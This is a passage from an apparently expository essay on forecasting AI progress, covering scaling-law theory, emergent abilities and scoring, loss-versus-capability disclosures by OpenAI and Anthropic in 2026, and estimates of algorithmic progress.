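2. A model can therefore detect real correlations up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). This distance, the model's horizon, is proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
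3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, the remaining loss above the floor comes mainly from what lies beyond it. Putting the horizon into n^(−γ) gives a loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues applied this to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
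|---|---|---|
| β (correlation) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fall in loss above the floor from ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

They then trained models on different amounts of each text. The observed exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range they tested for TinyStories and all of it for WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on the number of previous tokens a model can see. When they rescaled the curves for different numbers of tokens using the two measured properties, the curves fell roughly onto a single curve. This is better evidence than a match between two exponents, because a wrong theory would be less likely to predict the whole family of curves correctly.

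The theory from Cagnetta and colleagues is the most impressive result in this area, but it is only partly a derivation. There are too many possible passages to measure γ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Someone therefore has to train a good model on a text before using the theory to predict how models learn from it. They got consistent values from several kinds of network, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

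The theory also covers only the effect of more text on a model that has ample parameters and compute, but developers have to pay for all three. In the experiments, the horizon reached a few tens of tokens. Current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions, and nobody knows whether the theory holds at that scale. The theory assumes a network that learns quickly within its horizon, which Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect of shallow networks. They left open the possibility that an undiscovered kind of network would have a larger exponent than their theory allows, so a new design could make progress faster than they predict even if they are right about today's networks.

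### Is a fuller theory coming?

In April 2026, 14 researchers, including Michaud, argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) that a "learning mechanics" will describe how a network changes during training, much as ordinary mechanics describes how objects move. They note that researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every parameter at every step, which is more than is possible in most sciences, but that networks are hard to understand because they are complex.

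One of their examples is a pattern in training that theory only partly explains. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the parameters downhill on the loss by an amount proportional to a setting called the learning rate, η. In a valley with curvature λ, a step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and ends up further away than it began. In experiments, the curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would level off near 200. Theorists can explain well why the curvature stops rising there, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

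Theorists studying infinitely wide networks have also worked out how the best learning rate changes as a network grows, so developers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. This helps forecasters directly, because poorly tuned small models were one reason Kaplan's scaling law had the wrong slope.

Simon and colleagues write that researchers still do not know why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, and that no existing framework can reliably predict exponents in realistic settings, though they credit Cagnetta and colleagues with recent progress. Predicting the exponents is one of ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade. Their title therefore forecasts a discovery. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this forecast, because they predict only that someone will find a theory, not what it will contain.

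One historical argument is that many physical laws, including Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's, began as patterns in data and were explained later. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased because textbooks mostly leave out the patterns that failed, such as the Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of the planets, which seemed to hold for decades.

Sceptics object that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks most worth explaining are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do, but that is hardly a reason to think there won't be one.

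Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the current state of the field. The same theory of gravity describes a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, but deep learning has few theories that hold far outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. He counts scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks as partial exceptions. AI researchers often rely on testing instead of theory, whereas aeronautical engineers use tests to check that an aircraft behaves as theory predicts.

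Nguyen gives two reasons why theory has lagged behind. Developers can train a system directly to score better, without understanding it, so they need explanations less than other engineers do. They also keep building new systems that behave in new ways, which gives theorists more to explain. Nguyen adds that what a network does may have no short description that a person could understand. This worry is less serious for scaling laws because they describe averages. The gas laws do too, and they are simple even though nobody can follow every molecule.

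### Using a law before anyone can explain it

Engineers have often managed without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and the first aeroplanes owed a good deal to trial and error. OpenAI and Marin forecast the losses of large models very accurately without knowing why the loss curves had the shape they did. A regularity that has held over many orders of magnitude is worth taking seriously even if nobody has derived it.

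Engineers without a theory usually stay close to what they have tested. A bridge builder who doesn't know why steel stretches in proportion to its load can pull a sample until it snaps, then keep the bridge's loads well below that point. An AI developer can't do the same with a scaling law, because finding where the curve bends requires training the model whose results the developer wanted to forecast.

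The flow of water through pipes shows what a theory could add. Around 1840 the physician Jean Poiseuille found that the flow through very narrow tubes is proportional to the pressure. At the same speed in a wide pipe, this rule can fail badly because the water becomes turbulent, and the pressure needed then rises almost as the square of the speed. More measurements of slow flow in narrow tubes would not have revealed this. In 1883 the engineer Osborne Reynolds showed that the onset of turbulence depends on the fluid's density times its speed times the pipe's width, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Turbulence usually begins when this number passes about 2,000. For water, that means about 20 centimetres a second in a pipe one centimetre wide, but only two centimetres a second in a pipe ten centimetres wide. Reynolds found the threshold by experiment rather than deriving it, so even a partial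 theory can be enough for an engineer to tell when a rule is about to fail.

No existing theory yet lets a developer predict the model size at which a scaling law will break down, as the Reynolds number helps engineers predict when a smooth flow will become turbulent. The theories do suggest different possible causes. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the range of model sizes over which the power law holds grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. This would explain why the law has lasted so long for language, and it is a reason to expect it to continue. They thought it would end when the training data ran out, when the loss reached its floor, or possibly when a model had to start learning finer variations in the data that smaller models could ignore. In Michaud's theory, the scaling curve would bend if the rarer skills stopped following the same power law as the common ones.

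The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues comes closest to giving a usable warning that a scaling exponent will change. In WikiText, the correlations between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond it. The models in the experiments had too little training text to learn correlations much beyond that distance, so the prediction used only the first rate. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once there is enough text to learn the longer correlations, even though the earlier losses would give no sign of it.

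## Does a predicted loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict particular abilities from it. Forecasters have had some success predicting average performance over many tasks and much less with single tasks. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in which models with almost the same loss differed greatly in ability.

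### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities. One was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Scores for versions of GPT-3 stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at about 10²³ FLOP. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted that larger models would also score close to zero.

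The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰:

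| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model's chance of answering correctly rises from about 11 to 60 per cent as its accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.95. Smaller models can improve without any visible change in the score, because a model with an accuracy of 0.5 per token solves only about one problem in a thousand and will most likely solve none on a test of 100.

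Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong, and the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. When they used more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a similarly strict score.

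This convincingly explains how a smooth loss curve and a sudden jump can describe the same models. It also suggests that forecasters would do better to predict the logarithm of p¹⁰ than p¹⁰ itself, because the logarithm is ten times the logarithm of p and so changes steadily when p does. OpenAI used the same idea when it predicted the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems.

The jump still matters to anyone using the model. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Someone deciding whether a model can replace a bookkeeper needs to forecast its exact-match score, even if another score changes more smoothly.

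A forecaster also has to know the accuracy per token on the specific task, which a scaling law for average loss doesn't provide. The average can stay almost the same when one ability improves a lot, as Branwen's pronoun example showed. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on some emergent tasks was falling while the scores stayed flat, but they pointed out that they could not predict from this how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

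Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. If it gives the three wrong answers 25, 25 and 20 per cent, it will choose correctly, but if it gives one of them 40 per cent, it will choose that one instead. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so we could forecast that loss perfectly and still not know whether the model will get the question right.

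Some jumps may be real, like the sudden gains on single tasks in Michaud's experiment. Schaeffer's argument doesn't explain why GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect either.

### Do past scores predict the next ones?

A forecaster could ignore the loss and extrapolate from the scores on each task. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) tried a simple version of this. If some tasks are easy for language models and others hard, scores that rose quickly on a task between a small model and a medium one should also rise quickly between the medium model and a large one.

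Vance used published results for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and its smaller versions. The gain on a task up to the version with 7 billion parameters had almost no correlation with the gain from there to the full model, both on BIG-bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects. Gains up to Gopher didn't predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For Google's PaLM, the gains between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the gains between 62 and 540 billion.

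Readers objected that the scores were too noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and a model that scores 50 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of five points. Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. The medium model's score counts towards both gains, so if it is too high by chance, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. The correlation would be −0.5 if there were only noise, and Vance did find a negative correlation among the smallest versions of Gopher. One reader answered that a correlation near zero must then include enough real signal to cancel the noise. Vance thought the two were unlikely to cancel so exactly every time.

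Another objection was that scores on most tasks follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Suppose that over three models, scores on one task go from 5 to 27 to 73 per cent, and scores on another go from 27 to 73 to 95. Both tasks follow the same curve, but the first gains 22 points and then 46, while the second gains 46 and then 22. Someone who knew the curve could predict both exactly, even though the task with the larger first gain has the smaller second gain. Vance repeated the Gopher comparison on a scale that straightens such curves and still found no correlation. A reader who looked at the PaLM results thought successive gains were positively correlated, especially on that scale.

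Vance's test is good evidence against assuming that performance on a task will keep improving quickly because it has just done so. It is weaker evidence that performance is unpredictable, because each comparison used only two steps, whereas forecasters can fit a curve to many model sizes.

In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues checked such curves on 46 tasks, using another team's tests of many small models. Scores followed a simple trend as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent). On the rest, scores were noisy or flat, got worse, changed direction or jumped. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could also alter the trend completely.

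The figure of 39 per cent is approximate, because observers disagree about which plots show a predictable trend. Reclassifying five borderline tasks could put the share anywhere from 28 to 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, half the tasks would have no trend that a forecaster could use. However, the models were so small that they scored close to chance on some tasks, and a forecaster working with larger models might do better.

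Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If a forecaster is typically wrong by seven points on each of 46 tasks, and the errors are independent, the typical error on the average is about one point. This is one reason a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can follow a fairly smooth trend while scores on the tasks within it do not.

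### Predicting one score from others

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used this regularity in 2024 to forecast harder tasks without training any models. They collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks and found that a few underlying numbers could account for nearly all the differences. Within a family of models built in the same way, those numbers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute than others did. The score on a harder task was then an S-shaped function of the underlying numbers:

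score = h / (1 + e^(−(a + bS)))

Here S is a model's general ability, h is the highest score it can reach, and a and b are constants fitted for each task. The full version uses several ability numbers instead of one. A task with a low value of a looks impossible for weak models, and then performance improves quickly, so an apparently emergent ability can be an early part of an ordinary S-shaped curve.

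Ruan's team fitted these curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The curves predicted well on several tasks that others had called emergent, and on tasks where GPT-4 had to act as an agent, taking a series of steps by itself. But the team predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This can help someone who has a model avoid an expensive test, but it is much less useful for predicting what a model will do before it is built, because the simpler scores don't exist yet.

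*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting language-model agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either a general ability number like Ruan's or an Elo rating based on which model's answers people prefer, and then predicted the score from that. A method that starts from the release date may forecast well, but it extends a trend over time, as Moore's law does, and doesn't depend on a scaling law for loss.

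In February 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling* addressed a narrower question: how high a score the best models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fitted this upper limit to earlier models and checked it against later ones. The limit was fairly stable for most tasks, so a developer could use it to estimate the score that a given amount of compute was likely to make possible. In mathematical reasoning, though, the limit kept rising, and a forecast from the earlier models would have been too low. Mathematics is also one of the subjects in which developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

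### OpenAI's losses and what came with them

Until November 2026, nobody outside the leading companies could compare the losses of several generations of their models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and listed some of the abilities that had appeared over those generations. OpenAI had measured the log-perplexity before reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The probabilities below are geometric averages, calculated from his figures as e^(−loss) on the assumption that he used natural logarithms.

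| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Only ten percentage points, from 37 to 47 per cent, separate a chatbot from a system that solves problems mathematicians could not, but small improvements multiply over a long text. The model at 0.76 would give a typical passage of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it, and a passage of 100 tokens about ten billion times.

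Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. This is strong evidence because he had better access to the figures than almost anyone, and he was arguing that loss matters. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the breakthrough, so it was looking for the ability but still could not say at what loss the ability would appear.

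Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, put it more strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his remark that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph. That seems correct, but outsiders couldn't have made the prediction in those terms because they had never seen OpenAI's test data or the scale of the graph. They could have predicted that AI would solve open mathematics problems by some date, and such a forecast could be right even if they didn't name the right loss.

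Pachocki expected more "transformative capabilities" when the log-perplexity reached 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not know what they would be and said that OpenAI might not be testing for them. His prediction is therefore hard to disprove. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same problem in the strong scaling hypothesis, although Pachocki at least specified the loss.

The date is uncertain too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the old pace, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and about two and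 a half to reach 0.68.

### How far to trust the graph

Toby Ord, who had criticised the cost of scaling in *The Scaling Paradox*, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted to using only a small amount of test data.

He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the graph for this. Loss is an average per token, so if a new system divides the same text into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. A model that predicted the whole text equally well would go from a loss of 0.91 to 0.96. OpenAI's graph shows almost no change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and this effect could have hidden a real improvement. It would not explain why the loss began to fall so steeply two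 years later.

Anthropic's figures give some independent support for a faster decline in loss, though the speedup is much smaller. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, so the pace had roughly doubled. Almost half of the decline since April came from the gap between the unreleased model and the best released one, whereas METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI excluded its unreleased model.

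Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different test data, so Anthropic's 0.225 doesn't mean that its model predicts text better than OpenAI's, at 0.732. Microsoft made a direct comparison possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into tokens the same way. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

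Even accurate losses are hard to interpret without knowing the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the company would have removed 59 per cent of the avoidable loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 0.761. If the floor were 0.30, it would have removed only 33 per cent. Pachocki listed the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure. He expected loss to fall more slowly as models approached the floor, but each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, extending the past relationship between loss and ability would underestimate what the next models could do.

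### The same loss with different abilities

Pachocki published the losses as part of a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits, measured partly by loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and wrote that it could forecast how strong a model would be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can then change the model's abilities a great deal.

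To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141. A forecaster who used one of these periods to estimate how much ability a given fall in loss would bring would have been badly wrong about the other.

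In early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4o but not trained to reason at length. It had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison than o3 for judging whether lower loss still helped GPT-4.5, because o3 had a kind of training that GPT-4.5 lacked, while neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasoned at length. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher, a substantial improvement. Better pretraining still seems to have helped, but reinforcement learning helped more and presumably cost less.

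The example of ten correct tokens helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, so it solves the whole problem only 11 per cent of the time. Now suppose that reinforcement learning trains it to detect each mistake and retry that step once. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, and the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 66 per cent, even though the model is no better at any single attempt. Real models miss some mistakes, but they can also retry a step more than once.

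Pachocki did not dispute this. He wrote in his original proposal that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. He favored loss because it stays informative, while benchmarks go out of date. For example, it would make little sense to test GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks. The two men disagreed mainly about how much weight to give loss, considering how much it misses.

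### When loss and ability changed pace

The timing of progress also shows that loss and ability are only loosely connected. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also started growing 40 per cent faster that year. Yet OpenAI's loss hardly changed in this period, and Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

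In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but the index showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no break in its own capability index either. METR also gave a wider range for the change in loss, between four and ten times, depending on how the trend was fitted. The absence of a break is a little surprising, since METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But a doubling is much smaller than the change in OpenAI's loss, so it would be harder to see in an index.

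Three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens, for instance to work through a problem. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so either kind of progress can raise the scores. OpenAI may have relied more on improving models' use of long series of tokens until 2025 and more on improving next-token prediction in 2026, with total progress steadier than either kind alone.

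This explanation fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 well, but almost any mismatch between loss and ability could be attributed to a second factor that nobody has measured separately. The METR researchers presented it only as a possibility. They could test it by measuring how much each model gains from being allowed to write more, and checking whether that gain and the loss together predict the index better than the loss alone.

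Loss looks like a better guide to ability among models from the same company and year. 机器之心 reports the loss and index score of seven Claude models from 2026, three of them unreleased. The loss ranges from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score from 169.9 to 186.3. The correlation between them is about −0.95, and a loss 0.01 lower goes with a score five to six points higher. One exception is an unreleased model from August, which had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points below it.

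The strong correlation across seven models is limited evidence that loss predicts ability, because almost everything about Claude was improving during 2026. A model's release month predicts its score nearly as well as its loss does. Mowshowitz raises the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematics results, which followed many other changes as well as a drop in loss. To separate the causes, a company would have to give the same reinforcement learning to several models that differed only in their pretraining, and then compare their abilities.

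Kaplan's summary, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), was that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". If OpenAI had trained another model to a loss of 0.90 in 2024, it could reasonably have expected the model to at least match GPT-4o's 127 points, but it couldn't have ruled out o3's 149. The lower bound is based on experience and isn't guaranteed, because a company could still spoil a good base model with bad later training.

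The relationship between loss and ability could also weaken if companies adopted Pachocki's limits. Kaplan warned that companies could make their losses look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without making the finished model less capable. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. He also expected a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which would widen the gap he had described between loss and ability. For these reasons he preferred to combine loss with an index of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

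## How much progress came from new ideas, and do new ideas arrive steadily?

Better methods seem to have contributed about as much to AI progress as extra computing power, but estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. In the lowest estimate, the compute needed to get the same result falls to about half each year, and in the highest it falls to a sixtieth. Small improvements have come often enough for forecasters to extrapolate them, but the largest have been too few to show a reliable rate. The gains from a single large idea can also look like steady progress for years.

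### What compute does not explain

Researchers can't count ideas and add up their effects, so they usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. They measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute would have produced with the old methods, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists have measured productivity in a similar way since the 1950s. They subtract the growth due to labour and machinery and attribute the rest, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a measure of our ignorance, to productivity.

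In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 127 models of other kinds. They estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, or 20,000-fold in nine years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, repeated the exercise with ability in place of loss. Their scale was an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They assumed that

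C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much models gain from compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate has three steps:

1. Meta trained each of three families of Llama models with one recipe at several sizes. Within a family only the compute should matter, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. The average was 0.168.
2. Subtracting k ln F from a model's capability leaves b. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
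3. To gain as much with unchanged methods, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Better methods therefore saved a factor of about six each year.

The best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of that.

The weak point is k, because the calculation divides by it inside an exponent, which magnifies any error. The first two Llama families gave annual savings factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

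A residual also includes anything the researchers failed to measure, such as better training data. And because compute and methods improved in the same years, their effects are hard to separate statistically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this might cut the 2024 estimate of the total gain by a factor of ten.

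Estimates also depend on which models are compared. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate includes gains from later stages of training and comes from a line drawn through the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching those models with ordinary methods would therefore look like a breakthrough.

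| Estimate | Period | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone* | Recent models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The first two figures cover only pretraining, while the others include reinforcement learning and whatever else improved the finished models. Even so, the differences between the figures are large enough to change a forecast greatly. Over three years, a twofold yearly saving is equivalent to eight times as much compute, and a sixfold saving is equivalent to 216 times as much.

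### One idea can look like many

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual ideas behind the residual. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the newer components made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped. Even with published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100, far short of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

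Their explanation was that some ideas help more at larger scale. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−p) for an LSTM and as C^(−q) for a transformer, with q larger than p. The LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a transformer trained with compute C, so the transformer's advantage grows as C^(q/p − 1). The growth rates Gundlach and colleagues report imply that q/p − 1 is about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute would then slightly more than double the transformer's advantage.

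They extended the curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and found a total saving of 3,360 times:

| Change | Saving at 2023's compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Hoffmann's division of compute between model size and text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes | 2.6 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. Of the two, only the transformer was a new design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the other as correcting a mistake, since developers had been following Kaplan's faulty advice.

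The apparent rate of progress depends on the starting point. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers train them with more compute each year, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of about two. A researcher who uses the LSTM as a baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress every year even if there had been no new ideas since 2017.

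A smooth residual is therefore only weak evidence that new ideas arrive steadily, because part of it may be gains from one old idea. Those gains continue as long as budgets grow and slow when budget growth slows.

However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 comes from extending both curves far beyond the sizes tested. Researchers also stopped working on LSTMs years ago, and better settings might have made them scale better. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a figure that growing budgets can't have inflated, because it measures progress towards a fixed target. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. A good deal of algorithmic progress must therefore have been real even for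 a developer who never trained anything bigger.

### Anthropic's training compute

In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Other companies had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, so ranking models by training compute would have misplaced several of the best.

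Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made similar points the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The claim covers most Claude models, not all, and a reply to that post pointed out that the largest may well have used more.

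If Ho's sixfold estimate is right, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would perform as well as one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the methods of 2024. That would explain how Anthropic could lead without record-breaking training runs. But the disclosure covers only the compute used to train each released model, not the compute Anthropic used on experiments to find the better methods. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them at the scale where they matter, so the contributions of compute and ideas are harder to separate than the residual implies.

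### The transformer

Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which lets every token draw directly on any earlier one through a mechanism called attention. The transformer is better than recurrent networks at relating words that are far apart, and it trains faster on modern chips because it can process all the positions in a text at once.

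Some of the transformer's ingredients were well known. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014, and a team at Facebook published a translation system without recurrence a month before Google did. But no well-known forecast from before 2017 named such a design as the route to much more capable AI, and Google's team was mainly trying to improve translation. This is close to Popper's case of a discovery that nobody can describe in advance without making it. People quickly recognised the transformer's value, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year.

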